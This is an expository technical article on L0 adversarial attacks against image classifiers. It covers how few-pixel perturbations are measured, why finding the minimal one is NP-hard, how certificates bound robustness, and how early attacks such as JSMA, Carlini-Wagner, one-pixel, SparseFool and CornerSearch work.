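# Speed and precision in L0 adversarial attacks, and what they mean for measuring the robustness of neural networks

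## What an L0 attack measures

An adversarial attack alters an input to a machine-learning model, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Most research on such attacks concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and most of it lets the attacker shift every pixel slightly. An L0 attack instead changes only a few pixels, but can change them by any amount. It is named after the L0 norm of a change, which is the number of entries in the input that differ from the original. Researchers use these attacks mainly to measure robustness. A network is fragile if changing three pixels is enough to switch its answer from "cat" to "dog", and less fragile if every successful attack has to change three hundred.

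Nearly all the measurements use three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes, which researchers usually resize to 224 by 224 pixels.

### Scores, margins and gradients

A neural network that classifies images takes each image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. An attacker cares about the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. For example, if a picture of a cat scores 7.1 for "cat" and 5.6 for the runner-up, "dog", the margin is 1.5. If the margin is negative, the network has misclassified the picture. An adversarial example is an altered input that is close to the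 original but has a negative margin.

Computing the scores for one input takes one forward pass through the network. A backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as each number in the input changes slightly. Many attacks use the gradient to choose how to change the input. Researchers measure how much computation an attack uses by counting its forward and backward passes.

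"Close" needs a measure of distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single entry, L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, and L0 is the count of changed entries. Take an MNIST digit and turn one pixel from black to white: all three distances equal 1. Now shift all 784 pixels by 0.01 instead. L∞ drops to 0.01 and L2 to 0.28, while L0 jumps to 784. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count where it was, but the name has stuck.)

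### Pixels or features

In a colour image, the count is ambiguous because it can refer to pixels or to individual colour values, called features. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a 32 by 32 picture has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 features. Changing the colour of one pixel changes up to three features.

Carlini and Wagner count the pixels an attack changes, and a pixel counts as changed if any of its three colour values changes. They did not consider it meaningful to let an attacker alter one colour but not another. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) count the same way and point out that an earlier L0 attack, by Papernot and colleagues, counted each pixel's colour channels separately. Zhong and Liu (2024) also count pixels in *Sparse-PGD* and call this the more meaningful choice. In *σ-zero*, however, Cinà,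 Villani and colleagues (2024) let every attack they tested set each of the 3,072 colour values independently.

The smallest number of features an attack must change to fool a network on a given image is at least the smallest number of pixels it must change, and at most three times that number. For example, the median perturbation that Cinà and colleagues found on one CIFAR-10 network had 20 features. A perturbation of that size can touch anywhere from 7 to 20 pixels.

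In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran one random-search attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 24 pixels and again with a budget of 24 features. On a network trained to resist L2 changes, the error rate under attack was 85.7% with the pixel budget and 63.4% with the feature budget. On a network trained to resist L1 changes (L1 being the sum of the sizes of all changes), the figures were 81.0% and 38.3%. A gap is expected, since changing 24 pixels can mean changing 72 features. "k = 24" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the reader knows what k counts, and Croce and colleagues call the two settings "not directly comparable".

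### The attacker's terms

A measurement of robustness also depends on what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call these assumptions the threat model and argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole network, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see some of the output, such as the class scores. Evaluators, like cryptographers, generally prefer white-box assumptions because a defence is poor if it depends on nobody learning how it works.

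An L0 attack limits how many input features the attacker may change. L2 and L∞ limits are easier to work with, but L0 suits some attacks and data better. Zhong and Liu mention broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs, which make strong changes to a small area. The road-sign example deserves some caution, since Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that real attackers may have little to gain from confusing self-driving cars. Counting changes is also the natural measure when a feature is either present or absent, as with many binary inputs, because such a feature can't be changed by a small amount.

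In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) describe the usual attack as altering all pixels while limiting the total strength of the change. Their own attack limits the number of pixels but not the strength. Geometrically, the usual attack explores a small ball around the image, while a few-pixel attack explores long, thin slices that run through the image to the edges of the space of possible pictures. A network could therefore resist attacks within the ball and still be vulnerable along the slices.

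Many networks have this weakness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports tests on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand small changes to every pixel, under either an L∞ or an L2 limit. When allowed to change up to 20 pixels, under 2% of the picture, the attack it introduces left between 3.1% and 11.8% of test images correctly classified. Public rankings of robust models would not have revealed this weakness because, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Frontiers*, the available benchmarks do not cover sparse changes at all.

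### From one image to a robustness figure

L0 attacks come in two families, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, separate by what each optimises. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. In symbols, for an image x with true class y, it tries to find the change δ that

minimises ‖δ‖₀, subject to: the network's answer on x + δ is not y, and every entry of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

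A fixed-budget attack tries to push the margin below zero by changing at most k pixels or features, where k is chosen in advance. It returns only success or failure at that k, whereas a minimum-norm attack returns the size of the perturbation it found.

Both minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks can measure robust accuracy, the figure that papers usually report. It is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack at budget k. Suppose a minimum-norm attack on five images finds changes of 0, 3, 8, 11 and 30 pixels, where 0 means that the network misclassified the original image. At k = 10, the network classifies only the last two images correctly, so robust accuracy is 40%. At k = 0 it is 80%, the network's ordinary accuracy. Plotting robust accuracy against k gives the robustness curve. A minimum-norm attack produces the entire curve in one run, whereas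 a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each k.

Papers also report the attack success rate, the share of images on which the attack worked, but they compute it over different sets of images. *AttackBench* defines it as one minus robust accuracy, which gives 60% in the example. Croce and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, which gives two out of four, or 50%.

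### What success and failure prove

If an attack flips a network's answer by changing 11 pixels of a picture, the minimum number of pixels needed to flip it is at most 11. Anyone can confirm the flip with a single forward pass, and later discoveries can't invalidate it.

If the attack uses up its allotted steps and finds nothing, either the network is robust on that picture or the attack was too weak, as Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The failure alone doesn't show which, and no number of failed attacks can show that a network is robust, because that requires showing that no attack can succeed.

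Croce and colleagues attacked the L2-trained network with up to 24 pixels allowed to change. PGD₀, a white-box gradient attack, produced an error rate of 68.7%. Their random search, which had no access to gradients, reached 85.7%. So PGD₀ failed on at least 17% of the test images even though a 24-pixel adversarial example existed for each of them.

Under gradient masking, a network's gradients vanish or point the wrong way, so an attack that follows them can fail even though adversarial examples are as plentiful as before. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect any ordinary network, appeared to work when it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks, including one for L0, that succeeded on every image they tried.

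Zimmermann and colleagues tried to find out how often defences are evaluated with attacks that are too weak. Their test keeps most of a defended network intact but retrains its final layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. An adequate attack has to find one. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack used in the defence's own evaluation failed this test. All 13 defences concerned L∞ changes, so the figure does not carry over directly to L0, but the test's reasoning applies to any norm. If anything, the problem should be worse for L0, because finding the smallest set of changed pixels is computationally hard and every practical attack approximates it.

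Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy at every perturbation size, because each change that a minimum-norm attack finds is at least as large as the smallest one that would work. A stronger attack finds smaller changes, so it can lower the measured accuracy toward the true value.

A lower bound on the number of pixels an attacker must change requires a certificate, a guarantee that no change within a given budget alters the network's answer. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) requires the margin to stay positive for every image that differs from the original in at most k pixels. For five pixels of an MNIST digit, there are about 2.4 trillion sets of pixels to cover, each with a continuous range of values, so certification methods have to analyze whole groups of changes at once. Some certificates are absolute, while others, including those of Levine and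 Feizi, hold with a stated probability. A failed certification is as inconclusive as a failed attack, because the network may be vulnerable at that budget or the method's estimates may have been too loose.

If an attack on an image succeeds with 11 pixels and a certificate for the same network covers 4, together they place the true minimum for that image between 5 and 11. The network is safe on this image at budgets up to 4 and unsafe at budgets of 11 or more, but its safety at the six budgets in between is unknown. A better attack that succeeds with 8 pixels would narrow the range to 5 to 8, while an attack that tries 7 pixels and fails would leave the range unchanged. The attack and the certificate must also be compared in the same units. If the certificate covered 4 features instead of 4 pixels, it would guarantee safety only against one-pixel changes, because changing two pixels can change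 six features, and the original range would widen to 2 to 11.

Across a whole test set, true robust accuracy at a given budget likewise lies between the share of images that a certificate covers and the share that survives attack. The gap can be wide. For Levine and Feizi's MNIST defence, the median certificate was 8 pixels, while the median change that attacks needed to break it was about 31.

### Accurate but slow, or fast but inaccurate

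Certificates take a lot of computation and often cover only a few pixels, so most of what we know about L0 robustness comes from attacks. The accuracy of that knowledge depends on how close an attack gets to the true minimum number of changed pixels, and attacks that get close have been slow. When Cinà, Villani and colleagues introduced the *σ-zero* attack, they described existing L0 attacks as "either accurate but slow or fast but inaccurate".

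In their measurements on a standard ImageNet network, an attack by Brendel and Bethge, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves back towards the original, needed a median of 7 changed features and took 232 seconds per image. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, which follows gradients in steps that take little compute, needed a median of 12 changed features and took 0.73 seconds. The slow attack would take more than two and a half days on a test set of a thousand images, so an evaluator with a dozen networks to compare will be tempted to use the fast one.

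Cinà and colleagues argue that the fast attacks lead people to overestimate robustness, and that the resulting "false sense of security" holds back work on effective defences. On this same network, when allowed to change up to 24 features, the fast attack failed on 37.4% of the images and the slow one on 22.5%. Running only the fast attack would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by about 15 percentage points.

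## Why the smallest set of changed pixels is hard to find

For a linear classifier, the smallest set of features to change is easy to find. With two classes, the classifier's margin is a sum of the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight, plus a constant. A given change to one feature therefore shifts the margin by the same amount regardless of the other features.

### A case that sorting solves

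Suppose a feature has weight 0.5 and value 0.9. Lowering it to 0, the smallest allowed value, cuts the margin by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A feature with weight −0.4 and value 0.25 has to go up instead, and raising it to 1 cuts the margin by 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. An attacker can compute the largest possible drop for every feature, then change the features in order from largest drop to smallest until the margin is negative.

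Say the margin is 1.0 and the five largest drops are 0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Changing the three features with the largest drops leaves a margin of 0.05, so the classifier is still right. Changing the fourth takes the margin to −0.10. No other three features would lower the margin further, so the minimum is four.

To count pixels instead of features, the attacker adds up the drops from each pixel's three colour values and sorts the pixels by the total. With more than two classes, the attacker repeats the calculation for each rival class and keeps the smallest result. Deng and colleagues use the same rule in their verifier, which replaces parts of a network with linear bounds. They find the lowest value a linear function can reach when k pixels change by subtracting the k largest pixel contributions from its original value.

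Adding a hidden unit turns the classifier into a small neural network. The unit takes two further features, u and v, which are both 0 in the original input, and computes max(0, u + v − 1). This is a ReLU unit, a standard building block that outputs 0 for any negative sum. The network subtracts 1.2 times the unit's output from the margin. Raising either u or v alone to 1 leaves the output at 0. Raising both to 1 makes the output 1 and lowers the margin from 1.0 to −0.2, so changing two features is now enough to change the classification.

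A search that adds one feature at a time, always taking the one with the largest drop, still changes the same four features as before. It never finds the pair because neither u nor v helps alone. The gradient doesn't reveal the pair either, because the unit's output is flat around u = v = 0. Swapping features one at a time also fails. With a budget of two, a search that has changed the 0.45 and 0.30 features is at a margin of 0.25, and swapping either one for u or v makes the margin larger, so the search has to swap both at once.

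Real networks may not contain many pairs like this. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a test on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks. The researchers stopped a search partway, swapped one changed pixel for a new one, and compared the swap's effect on the margin with the sum of the effects of restoring the old pixel alone and adding the new one alone. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00 on every network, so near those points the margin behaves almost like a sum. But each swap involved only one removal and one addition, so the test provides little evidence about groups of pixels that work only together.

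### Counting the possibilities

The set of pixels that a perturbation changes is its support. The most direct way to find the smallest one is to try every support of one pixel, then every support of two, and so on. An MNIST digit has about 2.4 × 10¹² supports of five pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ supports of 20.

The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* took between 138 and 166 seconds to run on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with up to 10,000 steps for each, on a single graphics processor. It tried at most about 72,000 supports per second. At this speed, trying every five-pixel support of one digit would take over a year, and trying every 20-pixel support of one CIFAR-10 picture would take about 2 × 10²⁹ years.

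Those times allow for only one choice of colours per support. If each colour value may be either 0 or 1, a pixel has eight possible colours and 20 pixels have about 10¹⁸ combinations. The best colour may also lie somewhere in between. (On small networks, exact verifiers can settle the five-pixel case anyway, by ruling out large groups of supports at once.)

A large number of possible supports doesn't prove that the problem is hard, however. A linear classifier has just as many, and sorting the pixels finds the best support without trying them all. The difficulty for neural networks depends on whether they allow a similar shortcut.

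### What complexity theory proves

The explanation often given in papers on L0 attacks is that the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe no such method exists.

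Cinà and colleagues support the claim by citing *Adaptive greedy approximations* (Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda, 1997), which is about approximating a signal, represented as a vector, as closely as possible by combining only a few vectors from a given "dictionary". Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda proved that this problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) under a restriction on the dictionary's size. In *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, Natarajan (1995) studied a closely related problem, which is also NP-hard: given a matrix A, a vector b and a tolerance ε, find the x with the fewest non-zero entries such that ‖Ax − b‖₂ ≤ ε.

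In both problems, a few numbers have to satisfy many linear equations at once, at least approximately, and a number that makes one equation fit better can make another fit worse. An attack on a two-class linear classifier has to satisfy only one inequality, which is why sorting is enough. These theorems aren't about neural networks, so they don't show by themselves that attacking one is hard. That requires a proof that networks can encode a hard problem.

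*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to explain a classifier's decisions. One of the problems it covers, "minimum change required", is the L0 attack in another setting. The task is to decide whether flipping at most k entries of an input made of zeros and ones can change the class a two-class classifier assigns to it. The paper proves that a computer can solve this problem quickly for linear classifiers, by sorting, and for decision trees, but that the problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units.

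The proof starts from Vertex Cover, a known NP-complete problem. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and the problem is to decide whether you can choose at most k points so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. In a triangle, one point is not enough because the opposite side has no chosen end, but any two points will do.

Barceló and colleagues turn the graph into a network with one input per point. ReLU units can act as logic gates. The unit max(0, 1 − u) computes "not u", and max(0, u + v − 1), from the earlier example, computes "u and v". "Or" can be built from these two. They wire the gates so that the network's output changes exactly when every line has an end whose input is 1. Starting from an input of all zeros, the smallest number of flips that changes the output is then the smallest number of points that covers the graph. A quick method for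 finding the smallest perturbation of any network would therefore also solve Vertex Cover quickly.

The theorem is about inputs of zeros and ones, but the same construction works for inputs with any value between 0 and 1. This is because a line with both ends still at 0 blocks the change of class, and raising an input partway uses as much of the budget as raising it fully. The proof needs only a small, fixed number of layers, so the difficulty does not come from depth either.

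The problem is probably hard even when an attacker wants to change only a few pixels. Vertex Cover is manageable when k is small, because it can be solved in time that grows like 2ᵏ times the size of the graph. For k = 5, that factor is only 32, so this is much faster than trying every set of five points. Barceló and colleagues show that there is probably no similar method for networks. When they treat k as a separate small quantity, the problem for six-layer networks is already as hard as a class of problems for which nobody expects such a method to exist.

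These are all worst-case results, and the proofs use circuits designed to be difficult. The logic gates in those circuits can imitate any logical formula, so in the worst case it is hard even to decide whether any input changes the network's answer, with no limit on k. On trained image classifiers, by contrast, Cinà and colleagues report that their attack consistently succeeds on every image once the budget is large enough. The theorems rule out a fast method that finds the minimum on every network, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. They don't establish how far a given attack is from the minimum on a given photograph.

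### Why gradients help less

Gradients work very well for L2 and L∞ attacks, where an attacker can improve a perturbation gradually. Every reduction in a pixel's change shortens the perturbation's L2 length, but the L0 count falls only when the change reaches exactly 0. Reducing a change from 0.3 to 0.2, or even to 0.001, leaves the count the same. The count's gradient is therefore zero wherever it exists.

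The set of perturbations allowed under an L0 limit is also non-convex. Under an L2 or L∞ limit the set is convex, so any point on the line segment between two allowed perturbations is also allowed. Under an L0 limit of one pixel, an attacker may change pixel A or pixel B, but the point halfway between those two perturbations changes both pixels and exceeds the limit.

Attacks commonly stay within a limit by taking a gradient step and then moving back to the nearest allowed perturbation. For L0, where the limit is k changed pixels, this means keeping the k largest changes and erasing the rest. Suppose k = 1, the attack has changed pixel A by 0.8, and a gradient step adds a change of 0.05 to the more promising pixel B. The attack then erases the change to B because it is smaller, and the next step starts from the same place. A much longer step could replace A with B, but gradients are less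 accurate over long steps.

Another option is to replace the count with the L1 norm, which is convex and tends to favour perturbations with few non-zero entries. Modas (2022) notes in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that the two problems have the same solution only under certain conditions. Limits on pixel values cause a further problem. Suppose the largest weight in the earlier linear classifier is 0.5. The smallest L1 change that removes the margin of 1.0 lowers that one feature by 2.0. But the feature starts at 0.9 and can't go below 0, so clipping leaves a margin of 0.55 and the attack fails.

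Modas saw the same failure on a large scale. An L1 version of DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear, fooled an ImageNet network on almost 100% of images while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 in a 224 by 224 image. When he clipped the pixels to valid values, the success rate dropped to 13%. Clipping during the attack instead of afterwards didn't help. This is mostly not a problem for L2 and L∞ attacks because they change each pixel only slightly.

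### The error of a full pixel change

An L0 attacker also has to predict the effect of a large change to a pixel. Predicting this from the gradient assumes that the gradient stays constant along the whole step. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes a bound on the resulting error.

Let v be the change to one pixel, with one entry for each of its C colour channels, and let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to those channels. The predicted change in the margin is g · v. Let λ be a constant such that if the pixel's colour values move by some distance, the gradient changes by at most λ times that distance.

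Now move the pixel gradually from its old colour to its new one. After a fraction t of the way, it has moved by t‖v‖, so the gradient differs from g by at most λt‖v‖. The margin's rate of change along the path therefore differs from the predicted rate by at most λt‖v‖². Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

|Δm − g · v| ≤ λ‖v‖²/2 ≤ λC/2,

where Δm is the true change in the margin. The last step holds because no channel can move by more than 1. For a colour pixel, the error is at most 1.5λ.

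The error limit shrinks with the square of the step length, so a step one tenth as long has a tenth of the predicted effect but only a hundredth of the possible error. An L2 or L∞ attack can therefore take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. An L0 attack can do this too once it has chosen its pixels. But choosing them requires knowing the effect of a full change, because a slightly changed pixel adds as much to the L0 distance as a completely changed one.

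Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and gradients of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The best predicted move raises red to 1 and lowers green and blue to 0, which reduces the predicted margin by 0.24 + 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.47. If λ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.3, so the margin is certain to fall by between 0.17 and 0.77. If λ is 0.4, the error could reach 0.6, and the margin might rise by as much as 0.13.

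Ranking pixels requires more accurate predictions than checking that one of them helps. Suppose λ is 0.2 again and a second pixel has a predicted drop of 0.20. Under the bound, its true drop could be anywhere between −0.10 and 0.50. This range overlaps with the first pixel's, so the second pixel could be the better choice. The order of these two pixels would be guaranteed only if their predictions differed by more than 0.6.

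The bound is only an upper limit on the error, and the true error may be far smaller, so a prediction that fails the test can still be right. The paper doesn't estimate λ for any network, and instead measures directly how well the predictions match the true changes. The smoothness assumption also holds only between the points where a ReLU network's units switch on or off, because the gradient jumps at those points. The paper therefore uses the bound to explain its measurements, not to forecast them.

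The bound also does not cover pixels that change together. In the example with u and v, the gradient correctly predicts that changing either feature alone will have no effect. An attack could perfectly predict the effect of each change to a single pixel and still miss the best pair. Applying the same argument to k pixels at once gives an error limit of λkC/2, where λ now covers all k pixels. For 20 colour pixels, this limit is 30λ.

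### Where an attack can spend its computation

No practical attack can examine every support, so its designer has to choose how to use a limited number of forward and backward passes. Trying another support takes another forward pass. Even changing one pixel at a time to each of the eight extreme colours takes 8,192 forward passes on a CIFAR-10 picture and about 400,000 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph. One backward pass is enough to estimate the effects of all those changes, which is why attacks use gradients despite their errors.

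An attacker with computation to spare can run one search for longer or start again from a different random support. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the two options for an early version of its attack in 13 CIFAR-10 settings. In nine of them, two runs of 10,000 steps were stronger than a single run of 23,000 steps, even though they used less computation in total. On one network trained to resist L∞ changes, with 20 pixels allowed, a single short run left 4.3% of images correctly classified, the long run left 3.6%, and the two short runs together left 3.3%. This is probably because a search can settle on a support that it can't improve, so more steps from there are mostly wasted. However, the long run did slightly better on both networks trained specifically to resist few-pixel attacks.

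An attack can also use passes to refine the colours of the pixels it has already chosen. With those pixels fixed, this is an ordinary continuous problem with 60 numbers for 20 colour pixels, and gradients suit it well. But it leaves fewer passes for trying other sets of pixels. In the same paper, using a quarter of the steps to refine colours made the attack no stronger than using all of them to swap pixels. That attack already gives each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the gradient, so refinement might help more in an attack that picks colours at random.

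Finally, an attack that has found a misclassification can prune its changes. It restores one changed pixel to its original value, runs a forward pass to check whether the network is still wrong, and keeps the restoration if so. Checking each of 40 changed pixels once takes 40 forward passes, which is much less compute than a search of 10,000 steps. However, pruning can only remove pixels from the set that the attack has already found. In the example with u and v, it would leave all four features changed, because restoring any one of them brings the margin back to at least 0.05.

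## 2016 to 2019: slow searches and quick linear approximations

The first L0 attacks on neural networks either took minutes per image or treated the network as linear and finished in about a second. Stronger attacks have since replaced all of them. Zhong and Liu combined two gradient attacks and a random search into an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack, and in November 2026 *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced a single search to replace the ensemble. The early attacks still matter because later ones reuse most of their ideas, and because many published robustness figures depend on them.

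### Adding pixels in pairs

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. It is a targeted attack that starts from the original image and adds changed pixels two at a time. At each step it computes the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class score changes with each input feature. For every pair of pixels it then works out two sums:

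- α, the rate at which the target class's score rises as both pixels get brighter
- β, the rate at which the other classes' scores, added together, rise

A pair qualifies if α is positive and β is negative. The attack picks the qualifying pair with the largest value of −αβ, sets both pixels to 1, removes them from the candidate list and recomputes the Jacobian. It stops when the network predicts the target class or the attack reaches its pixel limit.

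The attack uses pairs of pixels because few single pixels would pass both tests. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with rates of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, and another with rates of −0.5 and −6. The first pixel fails because it slightly raises the other classes, and the second because it slightly lowers the target. The pair passes because its rates sum to α = 4.5 for the target and β = −5.9 for the other classes.

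The attack is slow mainly because of the number of pairs. An MNIST digit has 306,936 of them, which is manageable. Carlini and Wagner estimated that a 299 by 299 colour image would require about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations at every step, so they recorded the attack as failing on ImageNet.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network, using 30,000 MNIST digits and targeting all nine wrong classes for each digit. When allowed to change up to 14.5% of the pixels, the attack reached the target class in 97.1% of cases. Successful attacks changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average and took less than a second each. A version that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

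The attack is imprecise because it never reverses a change to a pixel, even if later changes make that one unnecessary. Papernot and colleagues call it a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". Searching in pairs doesn't help with features u and v from the earlier example, which lower the margin only when they rise together. That's because the attack scores a pair using each feature's separate derivative, and both derivatives are zero at the original input.

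### Removing pixels one at a time

Carlini and Wagner worked in the opposite direction. Their L0 attack begins with permission to change every pixel and withdraws it from one pixel after another. It relies on their L2 attack, which looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is positive until the target class has the highest score, and c sets how much misclassification counts against the size of the change. One round of the L0 attack goes as follows:

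1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that may still change. Start with a small c and double it until the attack succeeds.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of f at the adversarial example. This estimates how much the pixel contributes to the misclassification.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributes least at its original value, permanently.

The rounds continue until the L2 attack fails, and the result is the last successful adversarial example. Replacing step 2 with a rule that freezes the pixel with the smallest change gave perturbations with 1.5 times as many pixels.

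The attack is slow because it runs a full optimisation in every round. If each round freezes one pixel, getting from 784 pixels to 16 takes 768 rounds. Carlini and Wagner shortened the rounds by starting each one from the previous solution, but they still found the attack 2 to 10 times slower than their own optimised version of the saliency map attack.

In return, it found much smaller perturbations. On a small convolutional MNIST network, with a random wrong class as the target, it changed 16 pixels on average, against 56 for the saliency map attack. (MNIST is greyscale, so each pixel is one feature.) It was also the first published targeted L0 attack to work on ImageNet. On the Inception v3 network it succeeded on every image, changing an average of 48 pixels to cause any misclassification, 410 to reach a random class and 5,200 to reach the least likely class.

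Carlini and Wagner describe the resulting set of pixels as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". Like the saliency map attack, their attack makes early choices that it cannot undo, but it chooses which pixels to leave out. The L2 attack tends to make many small changes rather than a few large ones, so in the early rounds it spreads the perturbation thinly over the image. A pixel that contributes little at that stage may be frozen, even though it might be very useful if changed completely. The search also ends if the L2 attack fails after a pixel is frozen, without trying a different pixel.

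### Evolving a single pixel

The one-pixel attack needs no gradients. Su and colleagues describe each changed pixel with five numbers, two for its position and three for its colour, and tune them by differential evolution. The search starts with 400 random candidates and runs for up to 100 generations. In each generation, it creates a new candidate for each existing one by shifting a randomly chosen candidate by half the difference between two others. The new candidate replaces the existing one if it does better, for example by giving the target class a higher probability.

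On the standard CIFAR-10 test set, changing one pixel fooled three networks on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the images they had classified correctly. The paper's better-known success rates, from 63.5% to 72.9%, come from the competition site Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10, in which many images have noise, blurring or other alterations. On ImageNet, the attack fooled AlexNet on 16% of 150 photographs.

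On the Kaggle images, the attack used an average of 12,400 to 20,000 forward passes per adversarial image, depending on the network, while trying every extreme colour on every pixel takes 8,192. Evolutionary search can also find colours in between, but for a single pixel it doesn't obviously need fewer passes than trying every extreme colour.

The one-pixel attack is imprecise because its search is limited, not because it relaxes the L0 count or fixes its choice of pixel early. Su and colleagues ran no more search iterations on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although they estimated that the search space was 50 times larger. The attack's 16% success rate on ImageNet is therefore a lower limit on the share of those photographs that a network can be made to misclassify by changing one pixel.

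The search becomes harder as the number of pixels grows. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) turned the one-pixel attack into a minimum-norm attack by allowing one more pixel each time it failed. On two CIFAR-10 networks, this modified attack needed a median of about two pixels and averaged 103 and 167 seconds per image. On an MNIST network it needed about 74 pixels and 310 seconds, while SparseFool's own attack needed about 13 pixels. A candidate with 74 greyscale pixels has 222 numbers to tune, so the evolutionary search was probably missing small perturbations that existed.

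### Treating the decision boundary as flat

Modas and colleagues' SparseFool attack took 0.14 seconds on the same MNIST network. It relies on the observation that a network's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, is nearly flat close to an ordinary image. When the boundary is flat, finding a sparse perturbation is a linear problem.

SparseFool first runs DeepFool, a fast L2 attack, to find a nearby point on the boundary. The gradient there gives each feature a weight, and together the weights set the direction of a flat approximation to the boundary. SparseFool then looks for the change with the smallest L1 norm that reaches this flat boundary while keeping every value between 0 and 1. It moves the feature with the largest weight as far as necessary. If that feature hits 0 or 1 first, the attack leaves it there and moves the one with the next-largest weight. This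 avoids the clipping failure that Modas saw with the L1 version of DeepFool.

Because the real boundary is curved, the new image may not have crossed it. If it hasn't, SparseFool repeats the procedure from that image. Most of the computation goes into the calls to DeepFool, because solving the linear problem takes no passes through the network.

A single setting, λ, controls how far beyond the estimated boundary the attack aims. Values close to 1 change fewer pixels but need more rounds and fail more often than larger values, which can succeed in one round.

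SparseFool fooled four standard ImageNet networks on every image. The median perturbation changed 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels, and the attack took 5 to 10 seconds per image on average. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, it was about 270 times faster than the one-pixel attack, but it changed about 11 pixels on one network and 13 on the other, compared with two for the one-pixel attack. Modas and colleagues acknowledge that SparseFool's solutions are often suboptimal and say they chose to give up some sparsity for speed.

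The imprecision comes from the relaxation to L1, and it would remain even if the boundary were flat. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 0.4. Feature A has weight 0.5 and can move by up to 0.9, so changing it alone can lower the margin by 0.45, which is enough to cross the boundary. Feature B has weight 0.6 but can move by only 0.1, which lowers the margin by 0.06. SparseFool moves B first because its weight is larger, then moves A by 0.68 to remove the remaining 0.34. The total movement is 0.78, compared with 0.80 for A alone, so SparseFool finds a smaller L1 distance but changes two features when changing one would be enough.

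### Trying every pixel first

In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) used more computation to avoid both gradients and relaxations. Their attack, CornerSearch, first changes one pixel at a time, trying each of the eight extreme colours at the corners of the cube formed by the red, green and blue values. If any of these changes makes the network misclassify the image, the attack stops.

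Otherwise, CornerSearch ranks the one-pixel changes by how far each moves the network towards a given wrong class. It makes one such list for every wrong class, plus one for misclassification in general. It then combines changes from the top N entries of each list, first two at a time, then three, and so on. The probability of drawing entry i is

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N².

Croce and Hein used N = 100 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At that setting, the first entry is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last, and the top 50 entries account for 75% of the draws.

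On a CIFAR-10 picture, the first stage, trying every single pixel, takes 8,192 forward passes. There are then ten lists, and the attack draws 1,000 combinations from each, so every additional pixel costs up to 10,000 passes. An image that needs k pixels therefore takes at most

8,192 + 10,000 × (k − 1)

passes. That is 18,192 for two pixels and 198,192 for 20. Croce and Hein stopped at 50 pixels, where the total reaches 498,192. The attack is therefore slowest on the most robust networks. It doesn't compute any gradients, however, and can run many of its passes in parallel, because no combination depends on the result of another.

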